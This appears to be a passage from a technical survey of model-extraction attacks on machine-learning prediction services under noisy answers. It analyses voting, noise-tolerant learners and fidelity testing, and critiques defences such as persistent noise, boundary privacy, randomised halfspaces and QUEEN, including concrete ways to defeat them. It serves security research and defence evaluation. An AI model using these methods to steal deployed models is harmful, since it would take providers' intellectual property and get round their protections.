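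At a flip rate of 0.4, these factors are 1.2 and 0.8. A wrong answer makes the true direction look less likely but doesn't rule it out, and correct answers soon offset this. Without noise, the factors are 2 and 0, and the procedure is binary search. When the queries run out, the learner chooses the most likely direction.

For a fixed flip rate, Chen and colleagues give the number of queries in each two-dimensional search as order

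log(1/ε) + log(1/δ).

With binary search and voting, it is order

log(1/ε) × (log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

With voting, each of the log(1/ε) steps needs its own reliable answer, so the total query count is the number of queries needed for accuracy multiplied by the number needed for confidence. The newer method's total is the sum of the two.

The theorem also gives explicit constants, but these aren't safe for calculating a query budget. At one step, the proof applies a Chernoff bound to the chance that the number of flipped answers exceeds its average by some fraction. That fraction should be the ratio of the threshold to the average, minus 1, but the proof uses the ratio itself. When ρ = 0.4, the ratio is at best 1.12, so the correct value is at best 0.12. Correcting this should make the constants much larger but not change the order of growth.

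The method also needs stronger assumptions than voting. Chen and colleagues assume that every label has the same flip rate and that the learner knows it, since ρ appears in the update rule. Proposition 1 allows the flip rate to vary between inputs as long as it never exceeds ρ.

### The constant-flip experiments

Chen and colleagues compared their method with voting on simulated halfspaces with 1,000 features. With the same number of queries, their method's geometric error was about a tenth of voting's at a flip rate of 0.01 and about a thousandth at 0.2.

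Chandrasekaran and colleagues implemented the same algorithm in about 150 lines of code and used it for model extraction against a server that flipped each label independently with a fixed probability of up to 0.4. The attack succeeded at every flip rate they tried and took between 1 and 20 minutes.

The $3.65 attack on Digits mentioned earlier, which used 36,546 queries, comes from these experiments. Chandrasekaran and colleagues ran it at a flip rate of 0.4 until the geometric error fell to 0.0001, and it cost about 40 times as much as the noise-free attack. At the same flip rate, reaching the same error took 15,960 queries on Breast Cancer, 5,968 on Adult and 5,112 on Wine, which has 13 features.

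According to Proposition 1, voting would need 2.05 million queries for the Digits attack, 56 times the experiment's 36,546. Part of that difference comes from the loose Chernoff bound, and using exact binomial probabilities reduces it to a factor of 11. The comparison still favours the experiment because its query count has no associated delta. As in the noise-free experiments, each run stopped when the copy was close enough to the known target, while the voting figures must also cover unlucky runs.

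The counting argument for noise-free answers gives a better idea of how good 36,546 is. Instead of up to one bit, an answer with flip rate ρ carries at most

1 + ρ log₂ρ + (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, which is 0.029 at a flip rate of 0.4. The minimum of about 841 noise-free answers for halfspaces with 64 features therefore becomes roughly 841/0.029, or 29,000, noisy ones. The experiment used only about a quarter more than that.

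Under this calculation, each tenfold reduction in the error should also take about 7,200 more queries, which fits the results on Digits. Going from an error of 0.01 to 0.001 took 7,416 more queries, and going from 0.001 to 0.0001 took 6,894 more.

When ρ is close to one half, each answer contains about 0.72 × (1 − 2ρ)² bits of information. No attack can therefore avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² in Proposition 1. A better attack could reduce only the constant and the factor ln(q/δ).

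### When the logarithm is unavoidable

Computer scientists have studied the same repeat-and-vote argument outside model stealing. In one standard problem, an algorithm must compute a function of n hidden bits. It can query any bit repeatedly, but each answer is wrong with a fixed probability. Gu, Li and Xu (2026) explain in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions* that if an algorithm needs R queries without noise, voting lets it succeed with on the order of R log R noisy queries. Whether fewer noisy queries are enough depends on the function.

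The logarithm is unavoidable for parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any single bit changes the result, so the algorithm must get all n bits right, and this takes order n log n noisy queries. However, order n queries are enough to find out whether at least one bit is a one, because the algorithm can check the bits quickly and repeat queries only for those that look like ones.

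*Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (2025) proves that computing a function of n bits takes at least order n log n noisy queries if changing any one of a constant share of the bits would change the result for an average input. Gu and colleagues extend this to functions that depend on fewer bits, which need at least order I log I noisy queries, where I is the average number of single-bit changes that would alter the result.

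This lower bound also applies to extracting a table that gives an arbitrary yes or no for each of n inputs. Anyone with a perfect copy could compute the table's parity, so making a perfect copy must take at least order n log n noisy queries. Voting is optimal up to a constant factor for this class when ε = 0.

If the adversary can accept a small fraction of wrong entries, the number of repeats doesn't have to grow with the logarithm of the table's size. Suppose the table has a million entries, the flip rate is 0.1 and the copy may be wrong on 1% of entries. With seven repeats, each vote is wrong with probability 0.27%, so the copy will have about 2,700 wrong entries, well below the 10,000 allowed. Seven repeats would still be enough for a table a thousand times larger. Proposition 1 requires every vote to be right because it has to hold for any learner, including one that fails if a single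 label is wrong.

### Votes on a fixed budget

Proposition 1 allows the adversary to repeat queries as often as the attack needs, whereas *CREDIT* (2026) considers a fixed total budget. The server protects a neural network by adding Gaussian noise to its outputs, and the adversary averages repeated answers to remove the noise. More repeats leave fewer queries for distinct inputs, and the accuracy of the copy falls rapidly. The paper concludes that averaging is economically impractical.

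That conclusion depends on the query budget. With 36,546 queries and 440 repeats of each input, an adversary could ask about only 83 distinct inputs, far fewer than the 900 that the noise-free attack on Digits used. A cap of 36,546 queries would defeat voting, but the method of Chen and colleagues copied the Digits halfspace with exactly that many. A cap therefore has to be low enough to stop noise-tolerant learners as well.

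More complicated models can also be copied despite constant flips. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests attacks on networks that classify items partly by the links between them. The server returned only labels, limited the number of queries and flipped 10% of its predictions. The paper's own attack still produced better copies than the other attacks tested. This ranking doesn't show how much the noise weakened the attack, and the experiments don't provide an epsilon or delta for other targets.

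## When repeating a query does not remove the noise

Majority voting works only if the server draws fresh noise for every repeat, keeps its flip rate below one half on every input, and returns one of two labels. The provider controls these conditions and can easily change them to defeat the vote, but the adversary may have other attacks that don't depend on repeating queries.

### The same wrong answer every time

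The simplest defense is for the server to store each answer and return it whenever the same input comes back. The server can avoid the storage by using the input and a secret key to decide whether to flip the label. Learning theorists call this persistent noise. Whether an input's label is wrong is random, but the label never changes, so a thousand queries for the same input give no more information than one.

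Persistent noise protects a model whose answers are unrelated to each other. For the table of a million arbitrary yes-or-no entries with a flip rate of 0.1, seven repeats per entry left about 2,700 errors in the copy when the noise was fresh. Persistent noise leaves about 100,000 errors, however many queries the adversary makes.

The noise protects the target less when the class has structure. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the target labels every number from some secret t upwards as yes. The candidates t = 500 and t = 501 differ only in the label of 500, and that label is wrong 10% of the time. Any attack that aims for a perfect copy therefore fails in at least 10% of runs for at least one of these two targets. But candidates seven apart differ in seven labels, and the majority of those is wrong only 0.27% of the time, so the adversary can still get a close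 copy.

For halfspaces through the origin, storing answers gives almost no protection. Multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its true label, so the adversary can send x, 1.001x, 1.002x and so on. The server treats each as a new query and draws new noise, and the adversary takes a vote over the answers as before. A server could rescale inputs before looking them up, but the adversary can find other inputs whose true answers are related.

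If the target is a parity rule, an adversary can overcome persistent noise by testing the same position with many different pairs of inputs. A parity rule answers yes if an odd number of ones appear in a secret subset of positions, so two inputs that differ only in position 7 get different true answers exactly when position 7 is in the subset. With 10% persistent flips, one such comparison is right 82% of the time, and the majority over 50 different pairs is wrong less than once in 100,000 attempts.

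Some learners do not need to repeat queries. A statistical-query learner uses only averages over many inputs, such as the share of inputs that have some feature and get a yes. Random flips at a constant rate change these averages predictably, so the learner can correct for them even if repeating an input always gives the same answer. Parity is a known exception, because no statistical-query learner can find the secret subset efficiently.

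A server that chooses which labels to get wrong, rather than flipping them at random, is in effect running a different model. If that model lies outside the hypothesis class, the adversary is back in the agnostic setting, where the guarantee is only that the error is at most opt + ε.

### Noise only near the boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) combines stored answers with noise that depends on the input. It flips labels only within distance Δ of the target's decision boundary, where most attack queries fall but few ordinary customers' queries do. To decide whether a query is in this zone, the server moves it by Δ in each direction along each feature and checks whether the label changes. With 113 features, that takes 226 extra model evaluations.

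According to the paper, this test misses no sensitive query, but that is true only if distance means the sum of the changes in all the features. With straight-line distance and 113 equal weights, the test detects only queries within about a tenth of Δ.

Inside the zone, the server flips the label with probability

1/2 − √(e^(2b) − 1) / (2 + 2e^b),

where b is a privacy budget (the paper calls it ε). At b = 0.01, the flip rate is 46.5%. This ensures *boundary differential privacy*: after seeing the answers to any two queries in the zone, an adversary who started with even odds on whether their true labels match still has odds within about 1% of even.

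The definition limits what two answers reveal, but an adversary can use thousands. It therefore doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that an adversary cannot locate the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries are issued". Even at a flip rate of 46.5%, the majority of 2,000 answers to different inputs on the same side of the boundary is right more than 99.9% of the time.

An adversary can also use the noise to locate the zone. Suppose the target is a threshold between 0 and 1, with a zone that extends 1/8 to either side. The adversary picks a point and sends 20 slightly different numbers around it. All 20 answers agree if the point is outside the zone, but inside it they all agree only about four times in a million. Nine steps of binary search, or 180 queries, find one edge of the zone to within 0.001. Another 180 queries find the other edge, and the threshold is halfway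 between the two.

The experiments tested a weaker adversary, who searched along lines for the boundary and trained a copy on the answers. With Δ = 1/8 and b = 0.01, the defence lowered the copy's agreement with the target on queries in the zone by up to 12 percentage points. Agreement stopped improving by 20,000 queries at the latest. The paper treats this as a theoretical upper limit, but it applies only to that attack.

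Placing the noise near the boundary did help. The boundary defence lowered agreement in the zone by 5 to 7 points more than a server that flipped labels everywhere, when the noise was tuned so that both copies agreed with the target equally often overall.

### Flip rates that approach one half

Proposition 1 requires one flip rate below one half that holds for every input. A defence that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2014, and that Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe and test, breaks this condition without making most answers unreliable. The server answers each query with a slightly different halfspace, drawn from a distribution it learns from its training data so that all the halfspaces are accurate.

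Suppose the weights vary around the target's by a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, and inputs have length 1. An input at distance m from the boundary then gets a wrong label with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds m/0.01. This probability is practically zero at a distance of 0.125, which is typical for a random input with 64 features, but it is 16% at 0.01, 46% at 0.001 and 49.6% at 0.0001. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, customers get a wrong label about 2.5% of the time.

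The problem is much worse for active learners, because they choose inputs whose answers they can't predict, and those lie close to the boundary. As the copy improves, the queries move closer to the boundary and the answers get noisier. In an attack with 900 queries and δ = 0.01, a query at distance 0.0001 from the boundary would need about 360,000 repeats, even with the better version of the voting formula, and a query on the boundary would need infinitely many.

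Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured this by classifying each of the dimension-coupling attack's queries with 1,000 halfspaces drawn from the server's distribution. The average flip rate was close to one half, sometimes slightly above it. An estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so chance may explain some of the values above one half. The attack no longer recovered the target. In the original experiments, on 15 datasets, the defence typically increased the geometric error of copies tenfold, with no notable loss of accuracy for customers.

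### Averaging random inputs

The adversary's best response is to replace carefully chosen queries with the attack described earlier, which averages random inputs multiplied by their labels. Most random inputs lie far from the boundary, where labels are reliable. Their contributions to the average cancel in directions perpendicular to the target's weights, w*, but add up along w* because labels are right more often than wrong. The average therefore points towards w*.

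Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the copy has geometric error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

m = (15π)²/ε² × d × max(1, dσ̂²) × ln(2d/δ)

queries, where σ̂ is the adversary's upper bound on the standard deviation of the server's noise and must be at least 1/√d. The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so reducing ε tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. Binary search would need only three or four more steps.

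For d = 64, δ = 0.01 and the smallest permitted σ̂, the formula gives 134 million queries at ε = 0.1 and 1.3 trillion at ε = 0.001. The experiments used far fewer, at most about 10⁴ for an error of 0.1 and about 10⁷ for 0.001, which would cost $1 and $1,000 at Amazon's price. These lower counts came from dividing the constant (15π)² by 100 or 1,000, so the proof doesn't cover the experiments. Without the defence, a version-space attack reached an error of 0.001 with 135 to 700 queries.

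The algorithm outputs "fail" if the average is shorter than 1/(12dσ̂). An implementation needs two corrections. The printed pseudocode sums the inputs without dividing by m, so the test would almost never report failure. The advice in the text to lower σ̂ after a failure is also wrong, because by the paper's own proof a failure means σ̂ was too small. The adversary should raise it instead, and doubling it can make the next attempt take up to four times as many queries.

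The proof assumes that the weights vary equally in every direction, but the 2014 defence learns which directions vary more. Uneven noise can change the average's direction. For example, if inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the target has w* = (0, 1), and the server flips 40% of labels in the upper right quarter and none elsewhere, the average points 14 degrees away from w*, and more queries don't correct the error.

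Majority voting over repeated queries would work against that server if its noise were drawn anew for each query. If the server also stored its answers, an adversary could use a modified perceptron, a learner that adjusts its weights after mistakes. This learner tolerates any pattern of label flips with a rate of at most ρ < 1/2, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that it needs on the order of d/(1 − 2ρ)² × log(1/ε) labels, up to logarithmic factors. A server can escape this result only by letting its flip rate approach one half on some inputs.

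### Many labels and numerical answers

With more than two labels, the vote depends on the gap g between the probability of the correct label and that of the most common wrong one. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the k − 1 wrong labels give

r = 2/g² × ln((k − 1)q/δ)

repeats per query. With two labels, g is 1 − 2ρ and this is the earlier formula. In the earlier example with ten labels and 70% wrong answers, the gap is 0.22. For q = 900 and δ = 0.01, the adversary needs 551 repeats, slightly fewer than for two labels at a flip rate of 0.4.

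The server can make its noise harder to remove by concentrating its errors on one wrong label. If it returns the correct label 45% of the time and a particular wrong label 55% of the time, a customer who takes a majority vote will tend to get the wrong label, however many times they repeat the query.

When the server returns numbers, the learner averages repeated answers instead of voting on them, but averaging never recovers the exact value. A learner proved to work with exact answers may fail with slightly wrong ones, so Proposition 1 doesn't carry over directly to numeric answers. Regression methods don't need the proposition, because they already allow for noise.

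Suppose the target is a linear regression and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If features must lie between −1 and 1, the adversary can estimate one slope with a standard error of 0.001 by querying each extreme 5,000 times, which costs a dollar. If the server accepts a feature value of 1,000, one query at that value and one at zero reduce the standard error to 0.00014. Noise of a fixed size therefore does not protect the slope unless the server also limits the inputs.

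Choosing queries helps less against such limits than it does for classifiers. In linear regression, the expected squared error after n noisy answers is proportional to 1/n, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a result that active learning can improve only the constant factor, not the 1/n rate.

### What the Model Privacy framework proves

All these defences trade the adversary's error against the customers'. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) put both in one framework, called Model Privacy. A defence's *utility loss*, U, is the average error it adds to customers' answers. For a classifier, that is the share of labels it changes. Its *privacy level* is

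the minimum over attacks of the maximum over targets f* in F of E[ loss(f*, f̂) ],

where E is the average over runs with n queries. The framework compares only defences with the same utility loss.

For halfspaces through the origin, Wang and colleagues prove that the privacy level without a defence falls in proportion to 1/n. With independent flips at a rate below one half, it still falls in proportion to 1/n. This agrees with Proposition 1, since such flips change only the constant, although that constant can be large.

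Shifting the boundary by a constant amount works better in theory, because the privacy level stays proportional to U however many queries the adversary sends. But this result applies to the hardest target in the class, and the defender's own model may be much easier to steal.

Suppose inputs fill a unit square and the target answers yes when x₁ ≥ x₂. The server adds 0.1 to the left side and answers yes when x₁ + 0.1 ≥ x₂, which changes 9.5% of customers' labels. The adversary learns the shifted line and, knowing that every target in the class has a boundary through the origin, moves it back. The copy now matches the target exactly, so it is more accurate than the service. This is harder for targets like x₂ ≥ 0.05x₁, where the shift pushes the boundary out of the square. The server then answers yes to every query, so the adversary can't tell which of these targets it holds.

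The framework has no delta either. An average error of 1% might mean that 98 runs in 100 produce a perfect copy and the other two produce copies that are wrong on half of all inputs. An upper bound on the average gives an adversary a PAC guarantee, because the probability of an error above ε is at most the average divided by ε. A lower bound on the average gives the defender no comparable limit on how often the attack succeeds.

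For numerical answers, the results favour noise that the adversary can't average away. If the correlation between two answers k queries apart falls only as k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, averaging n answers leaves about n^(−γ) of the noise variance. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 answers, about 40% of the variance remains, compared with 0.01% for independent noise.

How much the adversary's error can exceed the customers' depends on what the defender knows. Wang and colleagues prove that no defence can achieve a privacy level above the order of U against an adversary who predicts each value from the nearest answers received. If the adversary instead fits a polynomial and uses a standard criterion to choose its degree, their defence Order Disguise can make the ratio of the adversary's error to the customers' grow without limit. It adds a perturbation that resembles a polynomial of higher degree,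 so the adversary fits the wrong curve.

Order Disguise requires the defender to know the adversary's algorithm, and the main simulation added noise about as large as the signal. The theorems also mostly cover queries sent in one batch and drawn from the same distribution as customers' inputs. Wang and colleagues leave open the case in which each query depends on earlier answers, which is how the attacks on halfspaces work.

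### Turning a learning bound into a limit on answers

Another approach is to return the model's true outputs until the adversary has learned too much. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classifiers that return a probability for each class. It tracks how much of each class's central region a user's queries have covered. Once coverage passes a threshold, it returns false probabilities designed to push the training of a copy in the wrong direction.

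Theorem 2 of the paper is meant to set the threshold. For a chosen ε and δ, it limits the number of honest answers in the sensitive region to

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The derivation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a model's error on a random sample differs from its true error by more than ε. With this many examples, that chance is at most δ. The paper then treats this number as the most queries a server can safely answer.

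This reasoning is backwards, because a count that is sufficient for an accurate estimate does not establish what an adversary can do with fewer answers. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the formula permits 4,611 honest answers. An adversary copying a threshold needs only 149 random queries for the same guarantee, or five with binary search.

The formula isn't a valid learning bound either. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed before the sample is drawn, but the adversary trains the copy on the answers. Correcting for this makes the bound depend on the size or VC dimension of the model class, which the formula leaves out. The proof also compares two different errors, since it measures the true error against correct labels and the sample error against the target's answers.

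To rule out a guarantee, a query limit would have to be below the number of queries that every attack needs to achieve it. Every attack that guarantees a geometric error of 0.0001 on all halfspaces with 64 features needs about 841 yes-or-no answers, so a server could rule out that guarantee by stopping at 840. The limit would have to cover all customers together, because an adversary can open several accounts, and total revenue would be about eight cents. The adversary might still reach that error on some of the halfspaces or copy all of them less accurately.

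QUEEN's experiments are more informative than its theorem. The table gives accuracy on true labels for four image datasets. "Best copy" is the most accurate copy that any tested attack produced, and "labels only" is a server that returns labels without probabilities.

| Dataset | Service, no defence | Service, QUEEN | Best copy, no defence | Best copy, labels only | Best copy, QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
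| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 90.0% | 87.4% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 82.4% | 80.7% | 80.8% | 76.5% | 70.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 86.8% | 83.2% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 72.4% |

On CIFAR-10, an adversary who trained directly on QUEEN's probabilities got a copy no better than random guessing. An adversary who kept only the most likely label got a copy with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same attack without a defence. This loss of 2.6 points was about the same as the 2.7 points that customers lost. The defence did better on the other datasets, where the best copy lost 8 to 11 points and customers lost 2 to 4. On CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, withholding the probabilities achieved more than half of the reduction in the best copy's accuracy without changing any labels.

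### Who pays for the noise

The case for adding noise is strongest when the noise is confined to the decision boundary. Randomised halfspaces raised the price of a copy with geometric error 0.001 from a few cents to about $1,000 and hardly changed customers' accuracy. Flipping answers at a constant rate of 0.4 raised the price of the Digits attack to only $3.65 and would make the service nearly useless.

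But an attacker could copy the same randomised halfspaces to within a geometric error of 0.1 for a dollar or less. On rotationally symmetric inputs, that copy disagrees with the target about 3% of the time, which is good enough for someone who only wants to stop paying for queries. The noise is a bigger obstacle for a spammer who needs to locate the filter's boundary exactly.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which customers get the wrong answers. In the boundary defence of Zheng and colleagues, more than 80% of answers stayed correct in three of the four experiments, and the share was often above 90% with a smaller zone or weaker noise. The wrong answers all went to inputs near the boundary. If the model decides on loans, a borderline applicant gets a nearly random answer, and applying again with the same details gives the same result because the server stores its answers.

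## Testing whether a copy meets the guarantee

Many extraction attacks have no proven guarantee, and most proofs assume something the adversary can't be sure of, such as the hypothesis class or the flip rate. Once the copy is finished, the adversary can instead test it by sending fresh random inputs to both models and counting how often they disagree. This test works regardless of which attack produced the copy.

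### When the tests find no disagreement

Suppose the copy disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of inputs from D. The probability that m independent inputs from D all miss the disagreements is then below

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives ε = ln(1/δ)/m. If m tests show no disagreement, the adversary can state with confidence 1 − δ that the copy's error is at most this ε. At 95% confidence, ε is about three divided by the number of tests. Claiming an error below 1% at that confidence takes 299 tests, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Those tests cost three cents at Amazon's price.

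This calculation is the same as for a finite class, but without the ln |F| term. The adversary fixes the copy before drawing the test inputs, so there is only one model to consider and no union bound is needed. δ is now the largest probability, over the draw of test inputs, that a copy with error above ε passes the test.

A good copy can easily fail a test that allows no disagreements. A copy with an error of 0.5% agrees with the original model on all 299 test inputs only 22% of the time, and one with an error of 0.1% does so 74% of the time.

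Testing a copy can also cost far more than making it. The adversary needs about 94,000 tests without a disagreement to confirm, at 95% confidence, that the copy from the 900-query Digits attack disagrees with the target on at most one in 31,000 inputs drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution. Those tests cost $9.41, compared with nine cents for the copy. The attack needs few queries because it relies on the target being a halfspace, an assumption the test doesn't use.

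### When some tests disagree

If k of the m tests disagree, the upper bound on the error is the value q that solves

Pr[ at most k disagreements in m tests, if the error is q ] = δ.

The probability comes from the binomial distribution, and for k = 0 this is the test above. Ten disagreements in 1,000 tests give a measured error of 1% and an upper bound of 1.7% at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.9% for the same data, because it allows for the much larger random variation that occurs when the error rate is near one half.

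Showing with 95% confidence that a copy's disagreement rate is below 1% takes 473 tests if the copy disagrees with the original on one of them, 628 if it disagrees on two and 773 if it disagrees on three. The adversary has to choose the number of tests in advance. An adversary who runs 299 tests, finds a disagreement and then continues to 473 has given a bad copy two chances to pass, so delta has to be split between them.

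Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) argues that researchers should report classification results with this kind of bound, called a test set bound.

### Raising confidence by repetition

Testing can turn an unreliable attack into a reliable one. Suppose that, for any target, half of an attack's runs produce a copy with error at most 1%. The probability that eleven independent runs all fail is 0.5¹¹, or one in 2,048. At least one of the eleven copies therefore almost certainly meets the 1% limit, and the adversary has to test them to find a good one.

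Servedio describes the standard method, which dates from 1991. To get a copy with error at most ε, the adversary runs the attack several times with a target error of ε/2 and measures each copy's error to within ε/4. Any copy that meets the ε/2 target has a measured error of at most 3ε/4. If there is such a copy, the lowest measured error is also at most 3ε/4, so the copy with that measurement has a true error of at most ε.

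For ε = 0.02, 6,000 random tests are enough. The adversary queries the target once for each test input and compares the answer with all eleven copies, which cost nothing to run. A copy with 1% error disagrees on about 60 inputs, and on more than 86 with probability below 0.07%. A copy with more than 2% error disagrees on about 120 or more, and on 86 or fewer with probability below 0.07%. By the union bound, the chance of keeping a bad copy is at most

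0.05% + 0.07% + 11 × 0.07% < 1%.

The first term bounds the probability that all eleven runs fail, and the other terms are the share of δ allotted to the tests. The tests cost 60 cents and raise the confidence from 50% to over 99%. Each further run halves the first term, so the number of runs needed grows only with log(1/δ).

Each run needs fresh randomness, since repeating a deterministic attack produces the same copy eleven times. If, contrary to the assumption, the attack never works on this target, the tests will usually detect that too, because every copy will disagree with the target on more than 86 inputs.

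### Random tests in place of equivalence queries

Many of the exact learning algorithms that followed Angluin's work need equivalence queries, which no prediction service offers. The learner can instead compare its proposed rule with the target on random inputs. Any disagreement is a counterexample, which the learner uses to revise the rule before testing again. If the rule and the target agree on every input tested, the learner stops and outputs the rule.

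A learner may go through many rounds, and a bad rule could slip through in any of them. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018), which deals with sets of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" (Horn rules), makes the tests longer as the rounds go on. The i-th test uses

(i + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random inputs, rounded up. A rule with error above ε passes it with probability at most δe^(−i), and these probabilities add up to less than 0.6δ over any number of rounds. The learner therefore doesn't need to know in advance how many rounds it will take. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test uses 400 inputs and the tenth 1,300, and the first ten together use 8,500.

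The guarantee depends on stopping only after a rule has passed a test. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023) used a learner of this type to find out which occupations language models associate with "he" or "she". It limited the number of simulated equivalence queries, and Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* that it therefore has no PAC guarantee. When a run reaches the limit, its last rule may never have passed a test. The limit was practical because the algorithm can need exponentially many queries when Horn rules can't express the target.

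Ozaki and colleagues extracted decision trees from the same kind of model, BERT-based networks that fill in a missing word, without simulating equivalence queries. They built sentences from five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations, had each network predict the missing pronoun, and fitted a tree to one random sample of the answers. The most common rule in the trees linked "nurse" to "she".

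For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the calculated sample sizes ranged from 124 to 546, depending on the size of the tree and how many sample sentences it could misclassify. These numbers are large because the bound has to cover every tree in the class at once. Testing one finished tree to the same guarantee would take 11 fresh sentences if there were no disagreements, or 18 if there were one. Only 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences are possible, and six of the sixteen calculated sample sizes are larger than that. Querying each sentence once would have given the exact error, with no need for δ.

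### Testing against a noisy server

If the server flips each yes-or-no label with probability ρ, its answer differs from the copy's when either the copy is wrong or the server flips the label, but not both. The observed disagreement is therefore

ε(1 − ρ) + (1 − ε)ρ = ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ).

At a flip rate of 0.4, a perfect copy appears wrong 40% of the time, and a copy with 2% error appears wrong 40.4% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the measurement to 0.2 percentage points, half of that difference, takes 60,000 tests and costs $6.

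The adversary also has to know the flip rate very precisely. An adversary who believed it was 0.39 would infer an error of 6.4% from an observed disagreement of 40.4%. If the flip rate is the same for every input and the noise is drawn afresh for each query, the adversary can measure the flip rate about as precisely as the disagreement by sending a single input another 60,000 times.

If the noise is fresh on every query, the adversary can instead take a majority vote on each test input. Suppose the test should pass a perfect copy at least 95% of the time and fail a copy with 2% error at least 95% of the time. This takes about 163,000 queries with a single answer per input, or about 81,000 with voting (183 inputs, each queried 445 times). If the error to detect is 0.1%, the test takes about 65 million queries with single answers and 2.2 million with voting. Halving ε roughly quadruples the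 number of queries with single answers but only slightly more than doubles it with voting.

If the server stores its answer to each input and returns it every time, voting doesn't help. The adversary can still measure the total disagreement from single answers to different inputs, but can no longer find the flip rate by repeating an input. It may therefore be unable to tell a bad copy from a noisier server.

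Noise can also make a model look harder to steal than it is. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) attacked networks that turn each image into random pulses, so the same image can get different labels. For any given image, no copy can be expected to match the network's answers more often than the network gives its most common label. They call the average of this limit "output consistency" and estimated it by sending each input 25 times. It was 63.6% for a handwritten-digit classifier tested on random pixels.

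In one attack on this classifier, the copies agreed with the spiking network on 37.8% of random inputs and with a conventional network on 60.0%. Dividing 37.8% by 63.6% gives 59.5%, close to the conventional network's figure, so nearly all of the apparent resistance was noise. Across twelve combinations of attack and dataset, the same adjustment reduced the average gap from 19.1 points to 3.9.

Dividing by the consistency is a rough correction, because the copy's wrong labels sometimes match wrong answers by chance. In the two-label example, a copy with 2% error agrees with 59.6% of answers. Dividing by 60% gives 99.3%, for an estimated error of 0.7%.

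### How a test can mislead

An easy mistake is to test the copy on the queries used to build it. A copy that only stored the answers to 900 queries and returned "yes" for everything else would pass this test perfectly. Much higher agreement on old queries than on new ones is a sign of such memorization. A test input also stops counting as new once the adversary has used its answer to improve the copy, so each round of a simulated equivalence query needs new inputs.

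Testing on inputs from the wrong distribution is a harder mistake to notice, because the arithmetic is still correct. The adversary can check for it by repeating the test on inputs from another source. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use a model's explanations, warns that ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a decision tree. It recommends also testing on uniformly random inputs before claiming to have recovered the whole function.

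Random inputs can also distort the measured disagreement. Some of the random inputs Moshruba and Parsa used had negative pixel values, which no real image would contain. On two of the three datasets, the spiking network treated these values as zero, while the copy processed them unchanged. This may account for part of the disagreement measured on those two datasets.

Another mistake is to test many copies and report only the best result. Suppose an adversary has 100 copies, each with an error of 2%, and runs a separate set of 299 tests on each. The chance that at least one passes as "below 1%" is about 21%. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5%, the adversary can set delta to 0.0005 for each copy, which requires 757 tests per copy. They can also pick the best copy and test it again on fresh inputs, where its measured error will usually rise if it won by luck.

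Even a sound test only limits the average error. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) made thousands of variants of a copied income classifier by randomly switching off a few of its units. The variants agreed with the target at similar rates overall, but some differed from the unmodified copy on 8% to 10% of people. At least one variant gave a different answer for 20% to 74% of people, depending on the attack and settings. The average error is therefore of little use to an adversary who needs the target's answer for a particular person.

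### What published results support

Researchers usually hold both the original model and the copy, so they can compare them on as many inputs as they like. Carlini and colleagues used a billion random inputs and took the largest difference as their epsilon. They report that the models differ by more than epsilon on at most one input in a billion, but at 95% confidence their test only supports a limit of about three in a billion.

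The bound holds even though Carlini and colleagues chose epsilon after seeing the results. Suppose the difference exceeds some value t on exactly three inputs in a billion. The largest difference in the sample can be below t only if none of the billion test inputs is one of these, which happens about 5% of the time. For networks trained on images, random inputs are random pixels, so this test alone gives little information about photographs or digits. Carlini and colleagues' separate worst-case bound also covers these images.

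Testing one copy, however thoroughly, also leaves the attack's delta unknown. To estimate delta, researchers have to repeat the attack, and the zero-disagreement formula then applies with runs in place of inputs. Three successful runs out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%. Supporting a delta of 5% takes 59 successful runs out of 59, and the result holds only for the target they attacked. Moshruba and Parsa ran each attack three times, which was enough to show that agreement on random inputs could differ by up to 18 points between runs, but not to establish a small delta.

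Many papers leave out more basic information. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found no measure of success that all of them reported. Accuracy was the most common, although it means little without the target's accuracy, and fidelity was often missing. In 29 papers, it was unclear whether the copy had started from a pre-trained model, which can give the adversary a large advantage. No more than eleven papers made the same assumptions about what the adversary knows, so most of the published attacks can't be fairly compared with each other.

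Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity, leaving standard test sets unmodified, and checking whether the adversary's data overlaps with the target's training or test data. If the adversary queries the target to validate the copy, those queries should count towards the budget.

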